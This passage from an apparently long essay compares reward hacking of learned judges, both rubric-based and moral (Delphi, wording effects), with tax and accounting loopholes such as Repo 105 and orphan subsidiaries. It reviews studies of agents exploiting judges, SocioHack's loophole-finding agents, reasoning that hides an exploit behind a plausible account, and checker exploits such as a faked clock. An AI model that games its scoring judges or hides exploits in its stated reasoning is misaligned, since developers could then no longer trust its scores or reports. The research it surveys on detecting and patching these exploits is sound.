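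Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science.

The weak judge's own scores peaked at or near the end of training, long after the panel's scores had peaked, so they did not show the decline. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the same kind of gap, because exploitation widens it during training, while leniency only shifts the judge's scores by a constant.

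About a third of the wrongly credited criteria required several things, and the answer supplied only some of them. In other cases the judge credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted an answer on the right topic that did not make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

Using a stronger judge did not fix the problems with the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when it was given the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when it was not. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

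A possible reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9 percent to things it should avoid or get right. It is easier to list what a good answer includes than all the ways an answer can go wrong, so a moral rubric would probably have the same imbalance. The researchers ran each training configuration only once, and they caution that the panel, though a stronger reference than the training judge, is still made up of models.

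Judge-scored training can also produce real improvement. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions about scientific documents. Only the judge could read the relevant passage. The agent improved on four tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning unrelated to the documents. These tests have known answers, so a lenient judge cannot explain the gains.

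The most accurate judge is also not always the best one to train on. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that gave true-or-false verdicts with judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10. With one judge model, ratings agreed with the reference labels less often than true-or-false verdicts did, but produced better agents in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings can separate two answers that would both get "true," which gives the training algorithm more information.

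### Delphi and the effect of wording

The evidence on moral judges is thinner, and most of it comes from rewording a case to see whether the verdict changes. The Allen Institute's Delphi is the best-known example. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), it predicted the human judgment correctly in 92.8 percent of unseen test cases, which came from the same collection as its training data. When the public got access in October 2021, people looked for less ordinary cases.

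GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* reports that Delphi rated genocide as wrong, but as acceptable when users added "if it makes everybody happy." According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Delphi also rated drunk driving as wrong, but rated having a few beers while driving as acceptable when the prompt added "because it hurts no-one." Both additions asserted a good outcome, and Delphi gave that assertion far too much weight.

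Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi used context well when it rated ignoring a phone call from one's boss as bad, but justifiable during a meeting. Delphi's makers acknowledged that it struggled with excuses for unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

Delphi's makers described it as a model of what people judge, not as an authority on what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a model issuing moral judgments cannot avoid reinforcing norms. The objection is stronger when a developer trains an agent on the model's verdicts, because the agent also learns to act on the mistaken ones.

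Newer language models are much more capable than Delphi, but wording still affects their verdicts. To measure this effect fairly, researchers have to separate changes in wording from changes in the facts. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that if two versions of a question could reasonably mean different things, different answers are not a failure. It therefore uses pairs that differ only in whether the question is negated, so the correct relationship between the answers is known in advance.

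Other studies have varied the way a case is told:

- *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotional content to moral cases and tested seven models. Positive emotions made conduct seem more acceptable and negative ones less so, reversing up to 20 percent of yes-or-no verdicts. More capable models shifted less.
- *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models coped fairly well with superficial changes but were highly sensitive to the point of view from which a story was told. The way the researchers asked for the verdict also mattered, and in many cases it determined whether the narrator got the blame.
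- *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) asked models to allocate medical care between two patients, then added a fact in neutral or morally charged language. With charged language, GPT-5-mini changed its choice almost every time. The effect on GPT-5.2 was mostly limited to facts about wealth, where charged language doubled the rate of changed choices.
- *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports that social framing alone can shift moral verdicts, including in harmful directions.
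- *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the moral vocabulary associated with a verdict of "permissible" differs from one language to another, so a test in English may not reveal how a judge behaves in Russian.

These results concern only the description, one of the three things the lending agent can vary. They are also weak evidence of how far an agent could shift a judge's decisions, because the researchers chose the wordings in advance. An agent in training would keep whichever wordings worked best, so average effects probably understate the risk. But if susceptibility keeps falling as models improve, the best current models may be less susceptible than the ones in these studies.

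### Training an agent on a moral judge's score

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained agents on a moral judge's score. The agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They earned points from the game plus a bonus for the quality of their moral reasoning, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored from 0 to 4. Among other things, it checked whether the reasoning supported the chosen action and whether the agent seemed to be gaming the score.

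The training had some good effects. Singh tested the largest agent, with 27 billion parameters, on 205 moral scenarios, with and without instructions to adopt an amoral character. On a scale where higher means less ethical, the instructions raised the untrained model's score by 0.175 on average and the trained agent's by only 0.030. Training on random rewards gave almost no protection against the instructions, so the judge's scores must have carried useful information.

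But the 27-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on questions from the ETHICS dataset fell from 78 to 66.5 percent. The judge of reasoning may not have caused the drop, because accuracy fell by the same amount when Singh rewarded moral actions instead.

The clearest sign of judge exploitation came from a model with 2 billion parameters. The judge gave the model's reasoning nearly the same score every time, so the bonus did not distinguish good conduct from bad. Singh concludes that the model learned to say ethical things instead of acting ethically. The gap between words and conduct seemed to shrink in larger models, but Singh warns that they too could learn to write in a style the judge likes, or adopt the judge's moral views where those differ from people's.

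The experiment could not detect either problem because nobody had checked the judge against human moral judgments. Without a gold score, it also could not show whether the agents' true moral quality rose and then fell during training, as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' study.

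## How tax and accounting loopholes are built, and how far the comparison holds

Experiments on agents and moral judges are recent and few, but people have been getting around tax codes and accounting standards for generations, and some explain in interviews how they do it. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) draws on years of interviews with lawyers, accountants, companies and regulators in Britain and Australia, some of them from joint research with Christopher Whelan on creative accounting.

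McBarnet describes several ways people respond to a tax bill. They may pay willingly, pay and complain, or break the law, for example by carrying undeclared cash abroad. Those who can afford advice can also try creative compliance, in which lawyers repackage a client's affairs so that, on a literal reading of the law, the client owes little or nothing.

### Gaps, exemptions and thresholds

McBarnet traces creative compliance to two causes. One is the law itself, because legislators compromise, fail to foresee some cases, and have to use ambiguous words. The other is the attitude of people who treat law as material to work on instead of a policy to follow. Imperfect rules would do much less harm if everyone subject to them tried to respect their purpose.

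People with this attitude look for gaps in the law, for exemptions, and for precise definitions that they can stay just inside or outside. When the British government proposed to charge value added tax, a kind of sales tax, on household fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but left them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, paid the tax and reclaimed it, as businesses can. It then sold the institution hot water, on which no tax was due, so nobody bore the tax on the fuel.

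Exemptions work in a similar way. British employers and employees pay national insurance contributions on salaries, but they once owed nothing on shares. Financial firms therefore paid large bonuses in shares that employees could immediately turn into cash.

McBarnet (2010), in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, finds that precise rules are especially easy to avoid because an adviser can design a transaction to fit their exact wording. In McBarnet's banking example, a 1988 international agreement required banks to hold capital that could absorb losses, and gave the most credit for capital they never had to repay, such as ordinary shares. Within a year, one bank had issued shares that were legally permanent, and so arguably qualified, but that it could in practice redeem after five years.

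### The orphan subsidiary

A good example of a threshold scheme comes from British company accounts in the 1980s. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' profits, losses, assets and debts in its own accounts, so that investors could see everything it controlled. Under section 736(1) of the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board.

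McBarnet describes one of the simplest ways for A to control B without meeting either test. Suppose B has 50 ordinary shares and 50 preference shares. A takes the ordinary shares and its bank takes the preference shares, so A owns exactly half of the equity and fails the first test. A and the bank each appoint three of B's six directors, so A does not control who sits on the board and fails the second test as well. But A's directors have two votes each and the bank's directors have one, so A's directors cast six of the nine votes and win every disagreement.

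B can now borrow for risky ventures without its debts appearing in A's accounts. Suppose A's group has £100 million of equity and £100 million of debt, and B borrows another £200 million to buy a company. The group would report £3 of debt for every £1 of equity if its accounts included B, but it reports only £1 because they leave B out. The lower figure could raise the share price and the managers' performance pay, and make it easier to borrow more.

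The authorities had helped create this opportunity. In 1981 they successfully prosecuted the directors of a company called Argyll for including in its accounts a company it had not yet fully acquired. The directors had argued that they effectively controlled it. The Department of Trade then announced that companies had to follow the legal definitions strictly. Companies with orphan subsidiaries cited the case and the announcement to argue that the law required them to leave these subsidiaries out of their accounts. Parliament broadened the definition in 1989.

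The two tests were proxies for control, since a company that controls another usually owns most of its shares and picks most of its directors. Manheim and Garrabrant would call the scheme causal Goodhart, because A obtained control in a way the tests did not measure.

### Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, used a scheme to change how its borrowing looked for a few days at a time. Banks often raise cash through repurchase agreements, or repos. A bank exchanges securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later for slightly more. This resembles a sale but works like a loan, and banks normally record it as one. The securities stay on the balance sheet, along with a debt for the cash.

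In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, a larger margin than in an ordinary repo. On Lehman's reading of a US accounting standard, it had given up control of the securities because the cash was too little to replace them. Lehman therefore recorded a sale, which took the securities off its balance sheet, and recorded no debt for the cash. It used the cash to pay off other debts. A few days into the next quarter, it borrowed money, bought the securities back and returned them to the balance sheet.

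A bank can use Repo 105 to lower its net leverage, which is roughly its assets, excluding certain secured lending, divided by its equity. Suppose a bank has $450 billion of such assets and $27 billion of equity, a ratio of 16.7. If it raises $50 billion through ordinary repos and uses the cash to pay off other debts, the ratio stays the same, because the securities stay on its books. If it does the same through Repo 105, its assets fall to $400 billion and the ratio falls to 14.8.

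Lehman's actual figures show a similar effect:

| Quarter ending | Repo 105 in use | Reported net leverage | Without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor usually treated a change of 0.1 in this ratio as significant, and Repo 105 moved it by 1.7 to 1.9. Investors, regulators, rating agencies and Lehman's directors did not know about the program. Lehman paid more for the cash than it would have through ordinary repos, with the same securities and mostly the same lenders, so that the loan would count as a sale.

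Lehman also had internal rules that limited how far Repo 105 could rise at the end of a quarter. A former financial controller said the limits were meant to ensure that the transactions had a legitimate business purpose. But no witness could give a business reason for the limits, and the bank did not follow them.

According to ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*, Lehman could not find an American law firm willing to classify its Repo 105 transactions as true sales. It relied instead on an opinion that the law firm Linklaters had written for its European operations. There was no suggestion that Linklaters had acted against UK law. When Lehman's American businesses wanted to use Repo 105, they first transferred their securities to the London business. Similarly, an agent that could choose among several judges would need only one of them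 to approve.

Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy examiner, did not decide whether Lehman's Repo 105 program complied with the accounting standard. Even if it did, there was enough evidence to argue in court that Lehman's accounts were misleading, because they did not disclose the program.

Lehman changed all three things the lending agent can change. It changed the act by handing over more securities, the circumstances by using London and timing the deals for the end of a quarter, and the description by calling a loan a sale.

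### Advisers and the protection of a legal argument

Most companies do not invent these schemes themselves. A banking lawyer interviewed by McBarnet said that traders ask clients what they need, build pricing models, and then ask "what legal hurdles are there?" Another interviewee said that if the law is inconvenient for a proposal, the lawyer must get around it.

Banks sold schemes for hiding debt and also took part in them, for example by acting as the independent investor that a scheme formally required. One department might help a client hide debt while another lent to the same client on condition that its debt stayed below a limit. A bank's head of compliance complained of "snake oil salesmen" from investment banks who told young directors that everyone else was doing it.

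Advisers also study new rules closely. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, American accounting authorities tightened the rules on debts held in separate entities. In a 2003 research report, the bank Nomura went through the new wording looking for ways to keep such entities off the balance sheet. It considered using an exclusion, or dividing the financial interests among so many parties that none held a majority. The best option would be to measure those interests by a defensible method that did not closely match the real risks and benefits. In reward-hacking terms, Nomura was looking for a proxy score that would diverge from the gold score.

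Cornut St-Pierre points out in *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers* that techniques spread because elite tax lawyers also train others in their profession. Language models can now do some of these lawyers' work. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) tested whether models could understand and devise tax strategies from the text of statutes and court decisions. The results were mostly mediocre, but OpenAI's o1-preview produced a new strategy, apparently the first invented by any language model. Current models are far more capable than those tested.

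An adviser's legal argument is valuable even if it might lose in court. McBarnet notes that many schemes succeed only because nobody challenges them. When a scheme fails, the client has at least tried to apply the law and usually escapes the sanctions and stigma of fraud, a protection McBarnet calls "fraud insurance." The protection has limits, since prosecutors charged Enron's executives with fraud even though many of the company's devices were standard business practice.

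A simple calculation shows what the protection is worth. Suppose a scheme saves £100,000 in tax and the advice costs £10,000. If the authorities challenge it and win, the client has to pay the tax and a £50,000 penalty. If q is the chance of that happening, the expected gain is

100,000(1 − q) − 10,000 − 50,000q

The scheme is worth trying if q is below 60 percent, or below 90 percent if a respected lawyer's opinion removes the risk of a penalty.

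### Katz's case that loopholes are not drafting errors

Katz (2010), in *A Theory of Loopholes*, disputes the usual view that a loophole exists where a rule's wording fails to match its purpose, and argues that most loopholes have another origin. Katz's *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong* calls the usual view the "mismatch theory" and offers several counterexamples. Some religions forbid lending at interest, and believers have avoided the ban by having the borrower sell the lender an object and agree to buy it back later at a higher price, much as in a repo. These believers presumably don't think God worded the commandment badly. Katz adds that many people would rather mislead someone than lie, even when no law forbids either.

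Katz's own explanation comes from voting theory. *Legal Loopholes and Voting Paradoxes* (2018) retells Katz's example of a law school that wants to fine professors who return exam grades late. The faculty consists of three equal groups with these preferences:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radicals | €1,000 a day | €100 a day | No fine |
| Moderates | €100 a day | No fine | €1,000 a day |
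| Conservatives | No fine | €1,000 a day | €100 a day |

Two-thirds of the faculty prefer a €100 fine to no fine. But a professor who opposes the fine persuades the others to vote first on raising it to €1,000. The radicals and conservatives approve the increase. The moderates and conservatives then reject the €1,000 fine, and the school ends up with no fine.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it always follows one voter. Katz argues that legal rules face the same difficulty because they combine several principles, each of which ranks the options differently. The law of self-defense, for example, combines the right to resist an attacker with the principle that people should not use more force than necessary. Many legal systems do not excuse a killing if the killer could safely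 have walked away. A man who wants revenge might get around this rule by removing the option of walking away. He confronts his enemies in a park at night, where he cannot retreat safely, and provokes them into attacking him. In *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, Katz concludes that virtually all laws can be manipulated in this way, however well legislators draft them.

The theory does not fit the orphan subsidiary well. That loophole existed because the Companies Act measured control by shares and board appointments and left out votes, not because a clash of principles made it hard to decide whether A controlled B.

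Arrow's theorem also applies only to methods that combine rankings. A judge that scores each plan without considering the alternatives always produces a consistent order, although the scores may be wrong. Katz's argument is more relevant to judges that compare plans in pairs, and to moral questions where the answer depends on what else the agent could have done. For example, the lending agent might wait until other lenders have closed, then truthfully report that its loan is the borrower's only way to pay the rent by morning. More training data might not solve this, because a lack of alternatives really can make a loan more acceptable.

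Katz also argues that lawyers who exploit loopholes deserve no more criticism than politicians who use parliamentary procedure shrewdly. Huang (2013), reviewing Katz's book on the subject, asks whether this moral conclusion follows from voting theory. It does not seem to follow directly, because using a loophole could be wrong even if legislators could not avoid leaving it.

### Tax planning as a right

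Some people defend tax avoidance more simply, as something everyone is entitled to do. Cornut St-Pierre reports that they equate it with ordinary tax planning, in which people arrange their affairs to owe less, while critics see little difference between avoidance and fraud. Britain's highest court took the defenders' view in 1936, when it let the Duke of Westminster save tax by paying employees under formal deeds instead of paying wages.

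The argument for this right is that governments should take people's money only under rules people can know in advance. That argument is weak when applied to an agent, because the lending company does not have to warn its agent before refusing a new kind of loan, and the agent has no money of its own at stake. Customers and staff who rely on the agent may still want to know in advance what it will refuse.

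### Courts and learned judges

Creative compliance and judge exploitation both work by rearranging the facts to pass a test of form. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) uses this similarity directly by building training environments around ten types of regulatory loophole. In one type, people create problems to get credit for solving them. In another, people coordinate under rules that assume they act independently.

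McBarnet's second cause, the attitude to law, is harder to apply to AI agents. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) applies criminology to reward hacking, but only to suggest measurements and hypotheses, and it doesn't claim that machines are offenders. An agent may not need an attitude to exploit loopholes, because training can make exploitation more common without one. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 13.9 percent for a version with further reinforcement learning. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence from a single family of models. McBarnet wants to change the attitude itself, and some AI researchers hope to do something similar with agents.

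Courts and learned judges differ in several ways that affect which legal remedies might work:

| | Court | Learned judge in training |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Rules after the event, often years later | Scores each attempt at once |
| Number of cases | A small share of all arrangements | Often hundreds of thousands in one run |
| Changes of approach | Can reinterpret a rule in the case at hand | Usually fixed until developers retrain it |
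| Evidence | Hears both sides | Sees a description, sometimes written by the agent |
| Cost of losing | Tax, interest, legal fees and sometimes penalties | A lower score |
| Oversight | Higher courts and the legislature | The developers |

A tax adviser must guess how a court will see a scheme years from now, and courts can change their approach in the meantime, as British judges did in the Ramsay case in the early 1980s. An agent in training learns the verdict immediately and can adjust its next attempt. The closest equivalent McBarnet found was that advisers often asked British tax officials about hypothetical or anonymous transactions. The officials preferred not to answer, although the questions helped them learn about new schemes.

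An agent can also submit far more plans to its judge than an adviser could put variations of a scheme before a court. If it submits 256 plans at each of 500 training steps, it receives 128,000 verdicts.

An agent loses very little when an attempt fails. In the calculation above, the client had to weigh the tax saved against the adviser's fee and a possible penalty. An agent that can resubmit freely faces neither, so an attempt is worthwhile at any q below 100 percent. A low score during training makes similar plans less likely, but it doesn't take away anything the agent gained from earlier exploits.

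A court also hears from an opponent who has a reason to find the weak points in a scheme. The lending judge receives only the agent's file, and nobody argues the borrower's side.

Some differences favor developers. They can retrain a judge without waiting for a legislature, and replay a case with one fact changed to see whether the verdict depends on it. They can also record every plan the agent submits, whereas Lehman's regulators did not know that Repo 105 existed. But complete records can still mislead. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes "implicit reward hacking," in which a model's written reasoning hides the exploit by giving a plausible but false account of how the model reached its answer.

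### Telling an exploit from a good solution

Even with all the facts, regulators can struggle to decide whether a new arrangement is an abuse. McBarnet describes hybrid capital, which banks designed to count as debt for tax purposes and as equity for banking regulation. Thomas Huertas, a British banking regulator, wondered whether it was "admirable alchemy or invidious innovation." After Enron's collapse, Harvey Pitt, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had no ready answer when a member of an American bond traders' association asked him how the market could distinguish what the association's members did from what Enron had done.

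Calling something a loophole already implies that people should not use it. *Legal Loopholes and Voting Paradoxes* gives the example of the football manager Alex Ferguson, whom police stopped for speeding along the hard shoulder of a British motorway. Drivers may use the hard shoulder in a medical emergency, and Ferguson's lawyer successfully argued that an urgent need for a toilet qualified. Ferguson could reasonably say he had used the exemption for its intended purpose.

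AI developers have the same problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems, including exploits and real discoveries. When AlphaGo played Move 37, some Go players thought the person placing its stones had made a mistake. AlphaGo's win settled whether the move was a mistake, but moral questions have no final score to settle them.

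*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers who report reward hacking say how they decided what counted as an exploit and whether the behavior continued after they closed the loophole. Asking whether the behavior would continue also helps with financial schemes. If Lehman had been required to record Repo 105 as borrowing, it would have had little reason to pay extra for it. Chrysler designed its PT Cruiser so that American regulators would treat it as a light truck, but people would still have had a use for the car under the stricter passenger-car rules.

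The lending agent's 1 a.m. loans may include both kinds of case, since some borrowers may understand the terms and be glad to find a lender open.

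## Closing loopholes one at a time

The usual response to a loophole is to patch it with a specific new rule, criterion or training example. The lending company could deal with its 1 a.m. loans by forbidding offers between midnight and six. A patch is quick to write and changes nothing else. But advisers and agents adapt, and their next scheme may differ from the last only in the detail that the patch mentions.

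### From shares to fine wine

British financial firms that paid bonuses in shares to avoid national insurance went through many rounds of loophole-closing. HMRC's *EIM12000*, a page from the British tax authority's staff manual, dates the schemes to 1985, when the government removed the upper limit on earnings that counted toward employers' contributions. The law exempted payments in kind generally, so firms could also use assets other than shares.

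In McBarnet's short version of the story, the government extended the charge to any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange," and firms switched to fine wine. Employees could sell the wine as easily as shares, but no exchange traded it. Hansard (1997), the official record of Parliament, lists a longer series of patches:

| Year | Payments that became subject to contributions |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Financial instruments such as government bonds and shares, but not shares in the employee's own company |
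| 1993 | Gold and other commodities that people could sell on a recognized exchange or the London bullion market |
| 1994 | Gemstones, and alcohol on which nobody had paid UK duty |
| 1995 | Any asset for which trading arrangements existed |
| 1996 | Shares in the employee's own company |

The first patch didn't cover own-company shares. The tax authority estimated that closing this gap five years later would save about £30 million a year. Most of the other patches named assets that officials had already seen in use. In March 1993, a member of Parliament asked about bonuses paid in cocoa beans and gold (Hansard, 1993). HMRC also lists platinum sponge and oriental carpets.

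In 1998 the law changed to cover any asset that employees could readily convert into cash. According to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), advisers then moved to more complex schemes, such as paying a bonus as dividends on shares in a specially constructed company. In the latest year with figures, people with bonuses totaling at least £1.5 billion had tried to avoid tax and contributions. Ministers admitted that they could not always anticipate the avoidance industry, and warned that they would backdate future changes to the law to the day of the statement where necessary. Schemes using gold also returned, and Employee Benefits, a trade publication, reports that an official panel ruled against one involving gold bullion in August 2017.

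The patches may still have been worth making. A scheme that needs its own company costs more to run than a payment in shares, and some employers probably gave up. But nobody knows how much the patches saved overall. Ministers said in 1997 that employers' reactions made long-term estimates unreliable.

### The deadlocked joint venture

McBarnet's other example follows on from the orphan subsidiary, which let a parent company control another company while keeping that company's debts out of the group's accounts. In 1989 Parliament replaced exact counts of shares and board seats with a rule that a parent had to include any company in which it had a "participating interest" and over which it actually exercised control. Legislators refused to define these terms further so that advisers would have less wording to exploit.

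Companies responded with the deadlocked joint venture. Two companies each took half of a new company, and each claimed that it did not actually exercise control, because it could not outvote the other. If the venture borrowed £200 million, the debt appeared in neither group's accounts.

The patch had some effect, because a joint venture at least formally required a company to share control with a partner. But investors still could not see the debt in either owner's accounts.

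### Patching a judge

AI developers can patch a judge by adding a criterion to its rubric, or by adding a fixed rule that rejects a particular kind of answer before the judge sees it. They can also label examples of the exploit as unacceptable and retrain the judge on them. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that fool the judge and train it on those.

Lyu and colleagues tested fixed rules in four of their runs with math judges. In two runs, the rules blocked the kind of bad answer that the judge accepted most often. The agent had been exploiting a different flaw, and it exploited that same flaw first again. In the other two runs, the rules blocked the flaw that the agent had exploited first. The agent moved to another flaw, and the rules delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300.

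The delay can be this short because the agent is already collecting undeserved rewards from the next flaw when the developer blocks the first. In the main runs, agents had collected between 234 and 804 such rewards from a flaw before exploitation set in. Suppose exploitation sets in after 500, and the agent collects 3 per step from the best flaw and 2.7 from the next best. Exploitation of the best flaw then sets in at step 167. If the developer blocks that flaw, exploitation of the next one sets in at step 185, only 18 steps later.

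A judge retrained on examples can also learn too narrow a rule. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted it on 15 software directories until it agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9 percent. If the lending company retrains its judge on fifty rejected loans from the middle of the night, the judge may learn to reject loans offered late at night instead of loans that borrowers don't understand. The agent could then offer loans that borrowers don't understand to people hurrying to work at seven in the morning.

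### SocioHack

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* reports the largest test of repeated patching against an agent in training. The researchers built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real rules, such as those on insider trading, airline tickets and drug patents, whose loopholes the authorities later closed. They removed these patches and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 move those same loopholes to invented worlds, so that an agent cannot rely on what it has read about real institutions.

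The agent, a language model with 30 billion parameters, reads the rules and how outcomes earn points. It is instructed to score highly, with no mention of loopholes. In each round it writes six plans. A second model translates each plan into actions, works out their consequences from a description that the agent cannot see, and adds up the points. The system writes a patch for each successful exploit and adds the patch to the rules for the next round. A plan that violates a patch earns no reward.

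After ten rounds, the agent had found strategies matching 61.25 percent of the historical patches on average (recall). Of the strategies it found, 90.85 percent matched a historical patch (precision). Four other models trained the same way recovered between 46 and 52 percent of the patches.

In the airline system, passengers gain by paying less to reach their destination. The agent recommended hidden-city tickets, where a passenger books a cheaper flight to a farther city and gets off at the connection. It advised taking only hand luggage, since checked bags go on to the final city, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off unusual bookings. This plan matched nine of the ten real patches. The researchers warn that their method can match broad strategies to patches too readily, which may have happened here, since the plan also suggests comparing fuel surcharges.

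Training contributed less than a reader might infer from the headline figure. The untrained model recovered 53.75 percent of the historical patches when the researchers had it write 60 plans with no patches. In the invented worlds, it did better than the trained agent, at 60.6 percent compared with 52.1 percent. The results are therefore stronger evidence that language models find loopholes easily than that reinforcement learning is especially good at finding them. Some of the historical loopholes may have been in the model's training data, but memory of real cases doesn't easily explain its success in the invented worlds.

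The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the historical systems:

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches in force at the end | Round with the best score | Historical patches recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
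| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

Scores peaked in the first half of every run, so the patches made exploitation less rewarding, but the agent kept finding new loopholes. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, later plans kept the same exploit and changed its wording to comply with the patches. The researchers attribute this to patches that prohibited the visible result without addressing the mechanism behind it.

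By the last round, no plan passed in four of the five systems. The patches may have closed every route the agent could find, or they may have become so strict that honest plans would have failed too. SocioHack does not check whether an honest plan still passes, so the figures do not show which happened.

The researchers also tried to discourage exploitation without patches, by raising the penalties in the scoring up to 20-fold. At the highest setting, an agent on a simulated social network lost 2,000 points for a suspended account instead of 100. Higher penalties delayed the first loophole but hardly changed the share of historical patches that the agent recovered, probably because a plan that complies with the rules seldom triggers a penalty.

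Changes to the training method did little better. Average recall across three systems, on insider trading, corporate tax and bankruptcy, was 0.70 without a defense. The best defense, which made the agent's choice of words less random, reduced it to 0.57. But it also made the agent's plans less varied, and the agent needs that variety to learn. Other defenses, such as penalizing the agent for moving away from the original model, gave recall between 0.63 and 0.73, with no clear relation to the strength of the defense, so part of the drop to 0.57 may be chance.

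When the researchers asked the agent's own model to review the loopholes, it flagged only 37 percent of them as exploitative. It did best when a plan used explicit legal or ethical language, and often missed exploits that relied on ambiguous procedures or on how institutions interact. A moral judge built on the same model would probably miss similar exploits.

The researchers interpret SocioHack as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of real economic damage. The simulator simplifies how institutions work, the historical patches cover only loopholes that regulators noticed, and none of the trained agents was a leading commercial model. A language model decided which strategies matched which patches, although it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. The researchers did not test human attackers, formal checking of the rules or monitoring after deployment, and they caution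 that their negative results don't rule out an effective defense.

### Where adversarial patching has helped

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had more success by attacking a rubric before any agent trained on it. Its method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model has written for one question. An attacker then writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, if the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only for the word "Paris," an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

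A quality judge confirms that the defect is real and serious, and a repair model then revises the rubric. The loop keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. It runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The better answer scored higher 70.1 percent of the time with the original rubrics, 77.1 percent with the repaired ones, and 74.0 percent with the best competing method. Three models trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with models trained on other rubrics.

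The gains leveled off after the first few rounds. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the loop mostly improved existing criteria instead of adding new ones. The improvement depended on confirmed exploits. Accuracy was only 71.7 percent when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8 percent when it wrote answers without deliberate defects and nobody checked them.

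The leveling off shows that this attacker had run out of attacks, but a trained agent might find others. One language model also played every role, including quality judge, except marking the answers. Yang and colleagues warn that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a computing task. One agent tries to cheat the checker and a second patches it. A third tries to solve the task honestly, and a patch is kept only if the honest solution passes.

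The results depended heavily on the checker. In KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips, every task tested used the same checker. Agents could cheat, for example, by replacing the clock with one that always returned zero. Patching cut a strong model's success rate with publicly known exploits from 62 percent to zero. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, which were more varied, that rate fell only from 50 to 39 percent. When the model had to find its own exploits there, its success rate fell from 39 to 17 percent.

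The Terminal Bench patches also rejected good work, and the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76 to 65 percent. The problem was worse on KernelBench because the researchers had saved money by replacing the honest agent with a single reference solution. The patches blocked a standard way of submitting programs that the reference solution didn't use, and the final checker rejected every honest attempt in the test. After the researchers relaxed two of the defenses, the checker accepted more than 90 percent of honest attempts and still stopped every attack.

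*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a later version of this loop, with a judge that separates real exploits from legitimate solutions before anyone writes a patch. Developers also use parts of this approach in training. The language model report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes screening coding tasks for known exploits while an agent searches for new ones, then running audits throughout training.

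### Searching a law before it takes effect

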